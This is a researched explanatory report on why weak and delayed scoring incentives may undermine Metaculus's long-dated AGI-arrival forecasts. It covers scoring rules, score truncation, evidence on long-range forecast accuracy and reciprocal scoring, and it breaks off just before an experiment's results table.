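# Weak scoring incentives on long-dated questions and the reliability of AGI forecasts

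## How AGI date questions are scored, and why the reward is weak

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Estimates of when it will arrive come from surveys of researchers, statistical models and public forecasting platforms. Journalists and AI researchers often quote one of these platforms, Metaculus, where anyone can assign probabilities to future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. Metaculus combines the individual forecasts on a question into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Some forecasting researchers doubt that these medians deserve the trust people give to short-range forecasts when the question is long-dated and may stay open for a decade or more. Part of the reason is that forecasters get little reward for careful work on such questions,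 get it late and learn almost nothing about their mistakes.

### The two questions

Metaculus has two questions on when AGI will arrive. In one of them, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (question 3479), Anthony (2020) asked when a single system would first pass four tests. The system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns require common sense to interpret, and reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

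Question 5121 followed in August 2020 and sets a higher bar for a "general" system. According to the copy of its terms in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari using a robot body, average at least 90% on a broad question-and-answer benchmark, and solve programming problems on the first attempt.

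In late 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. Earlier that autumn, the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. At that time, the median for "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, with the middle half between September 2026 and November 2029 and about 1,800 forecasters.

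Both medians have moved a long way. In 2023 The Decoder reported that the "general" date had dropped from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, and that the "weakly general" date, at January 2026, was about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. The "general" median was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, and September 2032 in March 2026, and it is now April 2030 again. The "weakly general" median moved later, from October 2027 in late 2025 to June 2028 in mid-2026 according to Metaculus, and then moved earlier.

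### From a forecast to a score

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, and some rules reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die. If the score is p, the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, someone who correctly believes that a six has a 17% chance averages 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%. Under the logarithmic score, ln(p), the same person averages −0.45 with 17%, −0.54 with 5% and −0.51 with 30%, so they do best by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

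The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper, but it penalizes extreme mistakes less. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, the Brier penalty is 1, the maximum, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score for its sensitivity to events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

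On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates, and Metaculus takes the logarithm of the curve's height at the date when the event happens. Probability placed on nearby dates does not add to the score. A forecaster's Peer score is the average difference between their log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 50 for date questions. A Peer score of +50 on an AGI question therefore means that the forecaster's curve was about 2.7 times as high at the true date as the geometric average of the other curves. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero.

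Metaculus applies this to the forecast standing at each moment, then averages over the period from the question's opening to its scheduled close. Time before a person's first forecast counts as zero. If the question resolves early, the time left until the scheduled close also counts as zero. This last rule, called score truncation, is the main reason the AGI questions award so few points.

Metaculus's rule keeps forecasters from gaining by overstating the chance that a question resolves early. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved that a weighted Brier score on a rival platform, Good Judgment Open, was not proper, because a question due to run for 100 days could resolve after 10 and credit its early forecasters with full participation instead of a tenth. The incentive to misreport can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has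 a 10% chance of happening on day 10 and otherwise expects the question to resolve No on day 100. If the event happens, the first ten days make up the entire score; if it doesn't, they make up a tenth. Under a logarithmic score, the best forecast for those ten days is then 53%. Counting days 11 to 100 as zeros after an early resolution makes the first ten days a tenth of the score in both cases, and the best forecast returns to 10%. Sempere and Lawsen also examined a real question, whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, and found forecasts broadly in line with the dishonest ones that would maximize the expected score.

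For AGI, how much of the score is lost depends on the scheduled close date, which appears to have moved. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) listed it as 24 December 2199. The chart in Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy runs only to 2079, which would fit a close in January 2080. The table shows how much of a steady Peer score of +50 on question 5121 remains under each date.

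| How long the forecaster holds +50 | Final score, close in December 2199 | Final score, close in January 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 until AGI in August 2033 | 3.6 | 10.9 |
| August 2020 until AGI in April 2030 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| December 2026 until AGI in April 2030 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The top row is calculated by dividing 13 years by a total of about 179 or about 59 years, then multiplying by 50. The bottom row matters most for anyone deciding today whether to start work on the question. Forecasting clearly better than the crowd for more than three years would earn them about one point or three, depending on which total is used.

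Medals come later still, because Metaculus awards them for accuracy over fixed periods of 1, 2, 5, 10 or more years. Its *Medals FAQ* assigns each question to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close, and a question that closes early stays in that period. Otherwise an optimist who put 99% on ten five-year questions would look very accurate while only the Yes answers were in. So even if AGI arrives in 2030, a medal that counts question 5121 could not come before the end of 2079, or of 2199 under the older closing date. The medal would also depend on more than this one question, since the Peer ranking treats anyone with less than 30 questions' worth of forecasting as if they had 30.

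### The argument against long-dated medians

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) give the fullest statement of the incentive problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Ezra Karger is an economist, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments produced the "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. They argue that forecasters who must wait 10 to 20 years to learn how well they did feel less accountable for accuracy than those who find out in days. They are writing about tournaments on catastrophes, but the same problem applies to Metaculus' AGI dates.

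Discounting weakens the reward further. At 5% a year, $100 in 30 years is worth about $23 today, and there is no reason for points or prestige to hold their value better. The platform may also disappear or change its scoring before the question resolves, and any chance of that reduces the incentive to put in effort. A forecaster who thinks the chance is one in three should value the same $100 at about $15 today.

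Forecasters also gain little from updating on long questions. Suppose a forecaster reads a new paper, revises the curve and thereby gains 20 Peer points for a month. That adds about 1.6 points to the final score on a one-year question, but about 0.01 on a question that runs from 2020 to 2199. The forecaster could use the same time to work on several short questions, and Metaculus' Baseline medals, which add up scores over all questions, favour people who do.

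Long-dated questions also give forecasters little chance to learn. One forecaster, in a comment on *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, judged that their predictions became decent only after about 100 questions had resolved, and that a prediction with an unknown outcome teaches very little. Nobody will see 100 AGI-date questions resolve. Metaculus as a whole also has few old long-range forecasts to study. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counted only eight questions for which the forecast from five years before resolution could be scored.

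Karger and colleagues also point to Tetlock's earlier tournaments, where accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", experts committed to one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts in their own field. Tetlock attributed this to delayed feedback, which left the experts freer to follow theory over data. His explanation is plausible, but five-year questions are also harder than one-year questions, and the pattern alone isn't enough to separate the two causes. Karger and colleagues stress that their own curves for how accuracy declines over longer horizons are hypothetical.

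Real-money prediction markets have a similar problem because long-dated bets lock up capital. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discussed a reader's question about how a market could work for events 50 or 100 years away. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in 30 years if some event has happened by then trades at 10 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 2%. Betting against it costs 90 cents and returns 98 cents on average, a gain of about 0.3% a year. Government bonds pay more, so the trader has no financial reason to correct the price. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on deposits. Metaculus forecasters commit time rather than money.

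### What a weak reward does to a forecast

None of this by itself gives forecasters a reason to lie. If a scoring rule is proper, multiplying every score by 0.07 doesn't change the best forecast, but it shrinks the penalty for departing from it. In one of Metaculus' examples, a person who believes 80% and reports 90% lowers their expected Baseline score (a score measured against pure chance) from +28 to +21. In the 13-year case above, where 7% of the score remains after truncation, that loss shrinks to about half a point. Someone who wants to sound an alarm about AI, or to be on record as the person who predicted it early, might gladly accept that loss.

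Effort suffers more directly, and a model in Karger and colleagues' appendix helps to show how much. A forecaster who spends effort *e* gets a noisy signal of the truth, with variance 1/*e*. The forecaster pays a cost for the effort and loses utility in proportion to the squared error of the forecast, at a rate α that stands for how much the truth matters to that person for its own sake. Now add a prize for accuracy, worth *R* if it came at once but only δ*R* because it comes late, and let each unit of effort cost *c*. The best choice of effort is

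*e* = √((α + δ*R*) / *c*).

With the 30-year discount, δ is 0.23. A forecaster who works only for the prize (α = 0) cuts effort to 48% of what it would be with an immediate prize, and the variance of the error doubles. If the truth matters to the forecaster as much as the full prize does (α = *R*), effort falls only to 78%, and the variance rises by about 27%. The damage from a late reward therefore depends heavily on α, which the model treats as unobserved.

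Impatience can also give forecasters a reason to misreport, even under a proper scoring rule. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues that this happens when an event could occur at any time, and reports strong evidence from a real tournament that people respond to such incentives. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 30, receives the score on the day the question resolves, and discounts future points at 5% a year. A point is then worth 0.78 in the early case and 0.23 in the late one. Under a logarithmic score, the forecaster does best by weighting each probability by those values, which means reporting 77% for the early date instead of 50%.

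Metaculus' medal periods happen to remove this distortion, because the medal is awarded on the same distant date whether AGI comes early or late. However, few of today's forecasters will live to receive it. Those who care mainly about the score they see at resolution still have an incentive to shift their forecasts towards early dates, but so few points are at stake that this probably doesn't move the median much.

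Apart from that effect, we can't infer from weak incentives whether a median is too early or too late. Forecasters who put in little effort might keep an old estimate despite growing evidence for a nearer date, or they might overreact to headlines. Many could copy the Community Prediction, which earns a positive Peer score on average because the median beats most individuals. In that case, 1,900 forecasters would supply far fewer than 1,900 independent judgments, and the error could still go in either direction.

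### Other reasons to try

People forecast for reasons other than points. Karger and colleagues include intrinsic motivation in their model and expect public recognition to strengthen it, and many Metaculus users care about AGI for its own sake. The participation figures are consistent with this. The AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters and nearly 700 comments, while a question on Italian gas storage that resolved in 2026 had 99 forecasters. But the AGI question has been open for over six years, and someone who moved a slider once counts the same as someone who spent a month on the problem.

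Reputation is probably the better reply. A forecaster who argues for a date under a public name, in the comments or in print, can gain or lose standing long before any medal is awarded, as each year's AI progress makes the argument look better or worse. But this rewards persuasive arguments as well as accurate ones. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, someone who then worked at Metaculus advised readers to defer to the Community Prediction on short-term geopolitics but, on certain long-term questions, to examine forecasters' reasoning before giving their numbers much weight.

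The argument is also weaker than it was when the "general" median lay in the 2050s. With the median in April 2030, $100 paid on that date is worth about $85 today, and forecasters can reasonably expect to be around for the credit or embarrassment. But a nearer median doesn't change the scheduled close, so the truncated score is still tiny and the medal is still decades away. There are also still no past AGI arrivals to learn from. In the autumn figures, a quarter of the probability still lay beyond October 2036, and the old argument applies almost unchanged to those later dates.

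A separate complaint about these questions is that their criteria miss what people mean by AGI. A system could do every office job and still fail question 5121 because it lacks a robot that can build the model Ferrari. Another could pass all four tests and be useless at a project that takes a month. Better scoring would not fix this mismatch, because even a perfectly motivated forecaster has to predict when the written criteria will be met.

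A small reward gives people little reason to read the resolution criteria closely, and some may be forecasting their own idea of AGI. Unclear criteria also make a question more likely to end without a usable answer. Question 3479 uses the Loebner silver medal standard for its Turing test, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous".

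## What the record shows about long-range and AI forecasts

If weak rewards and missing feedback do much damage, long-dated forecasts should be less accurate than short-dated ones. This is hard to check because few forecasts made ten or more years ahead can be scored. Lower accuracy could also have another cause, since distant events are harder to predict even for forecasters with strong incentives.

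### Why the record is thin

Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts with horizons of at least ten years and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that very little can be learned from them. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 gave no standard for reliability. Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so a confident mistake looks the same as a hedged guess. They also rarely gave a simple baseline, such as a trend line, for judging how hard the questions had been.

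Muehlhauser commissioned a study of about 400 old forecasts but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. In 1978, one forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%. But the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and marked this one wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

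Two of Muehlhauser's other complaints bear on incentives. Many exercises had no concrete plan to check the forecasts, so participants had little reason to try to be accurate. Very few researchers had designed their studies to show which factors made forecasts better or worse. When an old forecast failed, the cause may have been low effort, a poor method or an unpredictable world. To separate these causes, researchers would have to reward some people more than others for the same distant questions, then wait ten years or more.

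Metaculus can't fill the gap yet, with its eight questions on which anyone could score a forecast from five years before resolution.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

There is more evidence about forecasts with shorter horizons. Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project collected political and economic forecasts from the 1980s onwards. Muehlhauser re-examined its scores and found a smaller drop in expert accuracy than is implied by the claim, for which the project is sometimes cited, that accuracy declines toward chance within five years. The experts' probabilities missed the observed frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead and about 16 on questions mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%.

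Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions lasting one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists record predictions, provide larger datasets of roughly 45,000 data points each. The longest forecasts look ahead almost four years on Metaculus and about ten on PredictionBook, though the typical forecast covers only a few months. Whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead in these data depends on what one compares.

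Across all forecasts, accuracy barely varied with how far ahead people made them. Longer-range forecasts were very slightly less accurate on Metaculus and very slightly more accurate on PredictionBook. More surprisingly, questions that stayed open longer on PredictionBook attracted somewhat more accurate forecasts, while Metaculus showed no detectable relationship. The expected pattern appears on both sites only in comparisons of early and late forecasts on the same question, where the later forecasts were generally closer to the truth.

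Long-range forecasts can score better than short-range ones, probably because people ask easier questions about the far future. Suppose forecasts about close elections have an average Brier score of 0.20 ten days ahead and 0.10 on the last day, while forecasts about rare disasters score 0.02 five years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead. Within each group, the later forecasts have half the error. But if the groups are combined, the five-year forecasts look ten times as accurate as the ten-day ones. A platform's good average score on long-range questions is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a hard one, such as the date of AGI.

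We also can't determine from these data how far ahead forecasting stops working. Under one plausible curve, Metaculus forecasts become nearly as bad as coin flips after 3.6 years, and PredictionBook forecasts after 18 years. Under another curve that fits almost as well, this happens after 75 days for Metaculus and less than one day for PredictionBook.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

A direct test over decades became possible in 2022, when the last of a set of 25-year forecasts came due. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, each for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a verified test. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders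 would change through secession, force or negotiation.

The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rows show the score a forecaster would have got by giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
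|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Errors grow with the time horizon in every row, partly because longer periods allow more change. More borders move in 25 years than in five, so a forecast of "no change" becomes less safe and even the base-rate score gets worse. Both groups' errors on borders were about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists kept much more of their advantage, and their error at 25 years was about half the base rate's. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened within 25 years and 9% to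 those that didn't.

They did this with very weak incentives. Tetlock and colleagues promised the forecasters anonymity and asked for quick best guesses, and the nuclear specialists spent about a minute on each country. Their results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the incentive argument, in which nobody forecasts well over decades without a good reward. More careful work might have produced even better scores.

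The result doesn't carry over easily to AGI. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions from so little data. All the nuclear successes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists could also consider factors that had mattered in earlier cases, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and felt threatened, while AGI forecasters have no such cases to draw on.

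### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most useful test of proven forecasters on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate and related risks. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. FRI rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasoning. It also scored some answers against other people's forecasts, because outcomes in 2100 won't be known for decades.

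These incentives were stronger than those in most long-range exercises, but about 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts still dropped out. Some participants later said that their effort had faded over the months.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

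| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four failures are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes. Anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to get them all wrong. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

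Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The forecasters seem to have held wrong views about particular technologies. Carelessness might have led them to predict the status quo everywhere, which would explain the AI results but not these overestimates.

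Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

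FRI also checked whether the people who did best on these questions held distinctive views about catastrophes by 2100. It found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero.

This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless on distant questions, because nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right. The participants were also fairly similar in accuracy, and 38 questions may be too few to reveal a modest relationship. If the most accurate participants had agreed that the risk was low, or that it was high, there would have been some reason to favor their view. But they didn't agree, so we can't use a superforecaster's record to decide which side to take in the dispute over long-run risk.

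Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts made in 1997 about whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat. Proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance of this happening within 25 years, and other forecasters gave 18%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same probabilities for it happening within 100 years, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better 25-year score doesn't help in choosing a forecast for 2097.

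The XPT also asked about AGI. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert in 2046, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. The criteria resembled those of Metaculus question 5121, except that the system had to learn an Atari game instead of assembling a model car. The superforecasters' median was 20 years later than the Metaculus median at the time, which was 2040. The XPT's test was probably the easier one, so a harder definition doesn't explain the gap.

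Hadshar's figures also allow a rough check on the effect of incentives. After the tournament, FRI repeated one question in a survey that didn't reward accuracy. It asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The experts' median fell from 19% to 10%, but at most ten of the 58 experts who answered in the survey had also answered in the tournament. The superforecasters had just spent months on these subjects and may have repeated what they remembered, so the comparison can't show what they would have said if they had never been rewarded.

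### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now tracks opinion on AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The panel's strict definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

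The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance before about 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The Metaculus median of April 2030 is about 20 years earlier. Some of that gap must come from the panel's demanding definition, but the XPT comparison suggests that some of it is real disagreement.

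The same wave included a question with a much shorter horizon. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the longest tasks any model completed with 80% success were 1.5 hours long. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts hadn't yet been proved wrong, but most of the progress the panel had expected over eight months had come within three weeks.

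In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists predicted a lower score. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

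Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters for AGI dates because AI may meet a definition based on test scores years before or after it meets one based on replacing professionals.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 28 years before the median date. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%.

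Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress over short horizons. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one within months.

### How much weak incentives explain

Weak long-run incentives can't fully explain why people forecast AI badly. The XPT benchmark questions resolved within about three years, in a tournament that rewarded accuracy. The METR question had eight months to run, and the Millennium forecast had even less. In all of these cases, forecasters tended to underestimate the speed of progress.

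Low effort may still have contributed, since Todd describes the panel forecasts as rushed and a short deadline doesn't guarantee careful work. But Todd also gives two more specific reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast values between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that, on many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

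This is a small piece of evidence from one person's own account, but it supports the part of the incentive argument about learning. Todd could see the errors within months and change method. Someone who makes the same mistakes about an AGI date may not find out until AGI arrives. Nearer results, such as benchmark scores, can help only if the forecaster knows how they relate to the date of AGI, and that relationship is disputed.

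AI forecasters offer another way to separate effort from difficulty, since they work through a question whether or not there is a prize. They have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 superforecasters still led the best language model on FRI's ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. In November 2026, Alexander reported that specialized AI systems equalled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind.

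Yet AI systems that make forecasts have underestimated AI progress too. If a lack of human effort were the main problem, they should have done clearly better than people on these questions, but Alexander describes no such advantage. The comparison isn't a clean test, because these systems learn from text that people wrote and may absorb the same assumptions about how fast AI can move. Some experts also told Alexander that there is nothing to explain, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20 and a few dramatic surprises don't prove that a method is broken. That is a fair defence of the Millennium forecast alone, but it is less convincing for forecasts of AI capabilities, which have erred in the same direction year after year.

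The success of AI forecasters on short-range questions does not establish how good they are at long-range ones. Developers can test them on thousands of resolved questions, but most of those ran for less than a year.

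## Scoring forecasters against each other

An organizer can score a forecast for 2050 now, without waiting for the outcome, by comparing it with other people's forecasts. Researchers call this intersubjective scoring. It gives forecasters the prompt reward and feedback that long-dated questions otherwise lack, but a whole group can agree and be wrong.

The idea of scoring people against each other's answers goes back at least to 1936, when John Maynard Keynes imagined a beauty contest whose entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants pick. Among later designs, output agreement rewards two people for giving similar answers to the same question. In choice-matching, people pick an answer and predict how others will answer, and each person's score depends partly on the predictions of those who picked the same answer. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* identifies talented forecasters by their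 similarity to their peers, before any question has resolved.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring is the version most directly relevant to long-range forecasting. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two independent teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Each forecaster's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their prediction and that median grows. If the other team's median date for AGI is 2040, a forecaster who predicted 2042 has a squared distance of 4, and one who predicted 2050 has 100.

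Each forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully. The best way to predict what that research will find is to research the question carefully too, so in theory forecasters who want the prize will look for the truth.

However, forecasters can do just as well by being lazy if everyone else is lazy too. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search they would say 100 million, and after serious modelling they would say 500 million. They win only if all three give the same number. If all three say zero, anyone who switches to 500 million alone forfeits the prize. The same is true of switching away from either of the other answers, so each of the three is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer.

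Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, even if they don't know it's Anna. Anna will say 500 million, so Bob and Charlie can win only by saying 500 million too, and the lazy equilibria disappear.

This also requires everyone to believe that careful people will reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for AGI. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts argued for months and few changed their minds. If Anna's careful work might lead her to either 2035 or 2060, Bob can't match her forecast just by working hard, because he also has to guess which camp she belongs to.

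### Private information, bias and collusion

A forecaster may know something the other team doesn't, such as the contents of an untranslated article. Using that information would improve the forecast but could move it away from the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This approach works less well for secrets. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model may be sure that nobody on the other team knows about it, and would then have a reason to leave that knowledge out of the forecast.

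Forecasters may also expect the other team to be biased, and copy the bias. The proposed remedy is to recruit people who have been well calibrated on many subjects, so that nobody expects a bias. But a good general record doesn't rule out a bias about AI, as the XPT superforecasters' errors showed.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest discouraging low effort by choosing forecasters who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and running a contest for the best written reasons, with outside judges. Collusion is a more practical problem, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. Organizers can keep team membership anonymous, monitor discussions and add more teams. They can also compare each forecast with that of a randomly chosen person on another team, so that colluding with one person helps less.

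### Why a public estimate changes the incentives

The same paper includes a model that resembles the earlier one for late rewards, in which effort *e* buys a more precise, unbiased signal of the true value θ. The forecaster's utility now also depends on how close the reported forecast *f* is to other people's:

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*).

Here *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, π is the size of the prize for agreement and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort. As before, α stands for how much the truth matters to the forecaster. The best report is

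*f* = (α E[θ] + π E[*f̄*]) / (α + π),

where E means the forecaster's expectation after seeing the signal. The 2021 paper leaves out the division by α + π, which Karger and colleagues include in their 2022 report. Without it, a forecaster with α = π = 1 who expects both the truth and the average forecast to be 2040 would report the year 4080.

In this model, each forecaster's only evidence is their own signal. A forecaster whose signal is 2045 expects both the truth and the average forecast to be 2045, so their best report is the honest one. The agreement prize also increases effort. If each unit of effort costs *c*, the best choice is *e* = √((α + π)/*c*), which is the formula for a late accuracy prize with π in place of the discounted reward. Someone who cares only about the money would put in about twice as much effort for an agreement prize now as for an equal accuracy prize in 30 years.

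AGI forecasters can all see the same public estimates. Suppose the public date is 2033, one forecaster's private research points to 2045, and the two deserve equal weight. The forecaster's honest estimate is then 2039. But if 80% of the reward is for agreement, the forecaster has a reason to report an earlier date, because everyone else will stay close to 2033.

Let *w* be the weight that each person's report gives to their own research, with the rest on the public date. This forecaster reports 2033 + 12*w*. Other people's research should point on average to 2039, the forecaster's best estimate of the truth, so their average report should be 2033 + 6*w*. Putting these into the formula for the best report, and counting years from 2033, gives

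12*w* = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 6*w*.

The solution is *w* = 1/6, and the forecaster reports 2035. If half the reward were for agreement, the forecaster would report 2037. If the whole reward were for agreement, everyone would report 2033 and their private research would not affect the result.

Forecasters who are pulled towards the public date also have less reason to do research, because they make little use of their own signals. In the model, the benefit of a little more effort is (α + π)*w*²/*e*². Adding the agreement prize multiplies α + π by five but cuts *w* from 1/2 to 1/6, so the benefit falls to 5/9 of what it was with no prize. In this case, a prize meant to encourage effort would reduce it. A modest agreement prize can still increase effort when forecasters trust the public date less.

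### Two experiments

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, share and oil prices, temperatures and earthquakes, all of which resolved within four weeks. After exclusions, the sample included 1,284 people from an online survey site. The researchers randomly assigned them to be scored on the outcomes, on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, or not at all. The five best forecasters in each scored group won $100, as did five people chosen by lottery in the unscored group. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and was scored on the outcomes.

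For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four others to show how uncertain they were. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the unscored group's average is zero and lower is better. The unscored group's median is below zero because a few very large errors raised its average.

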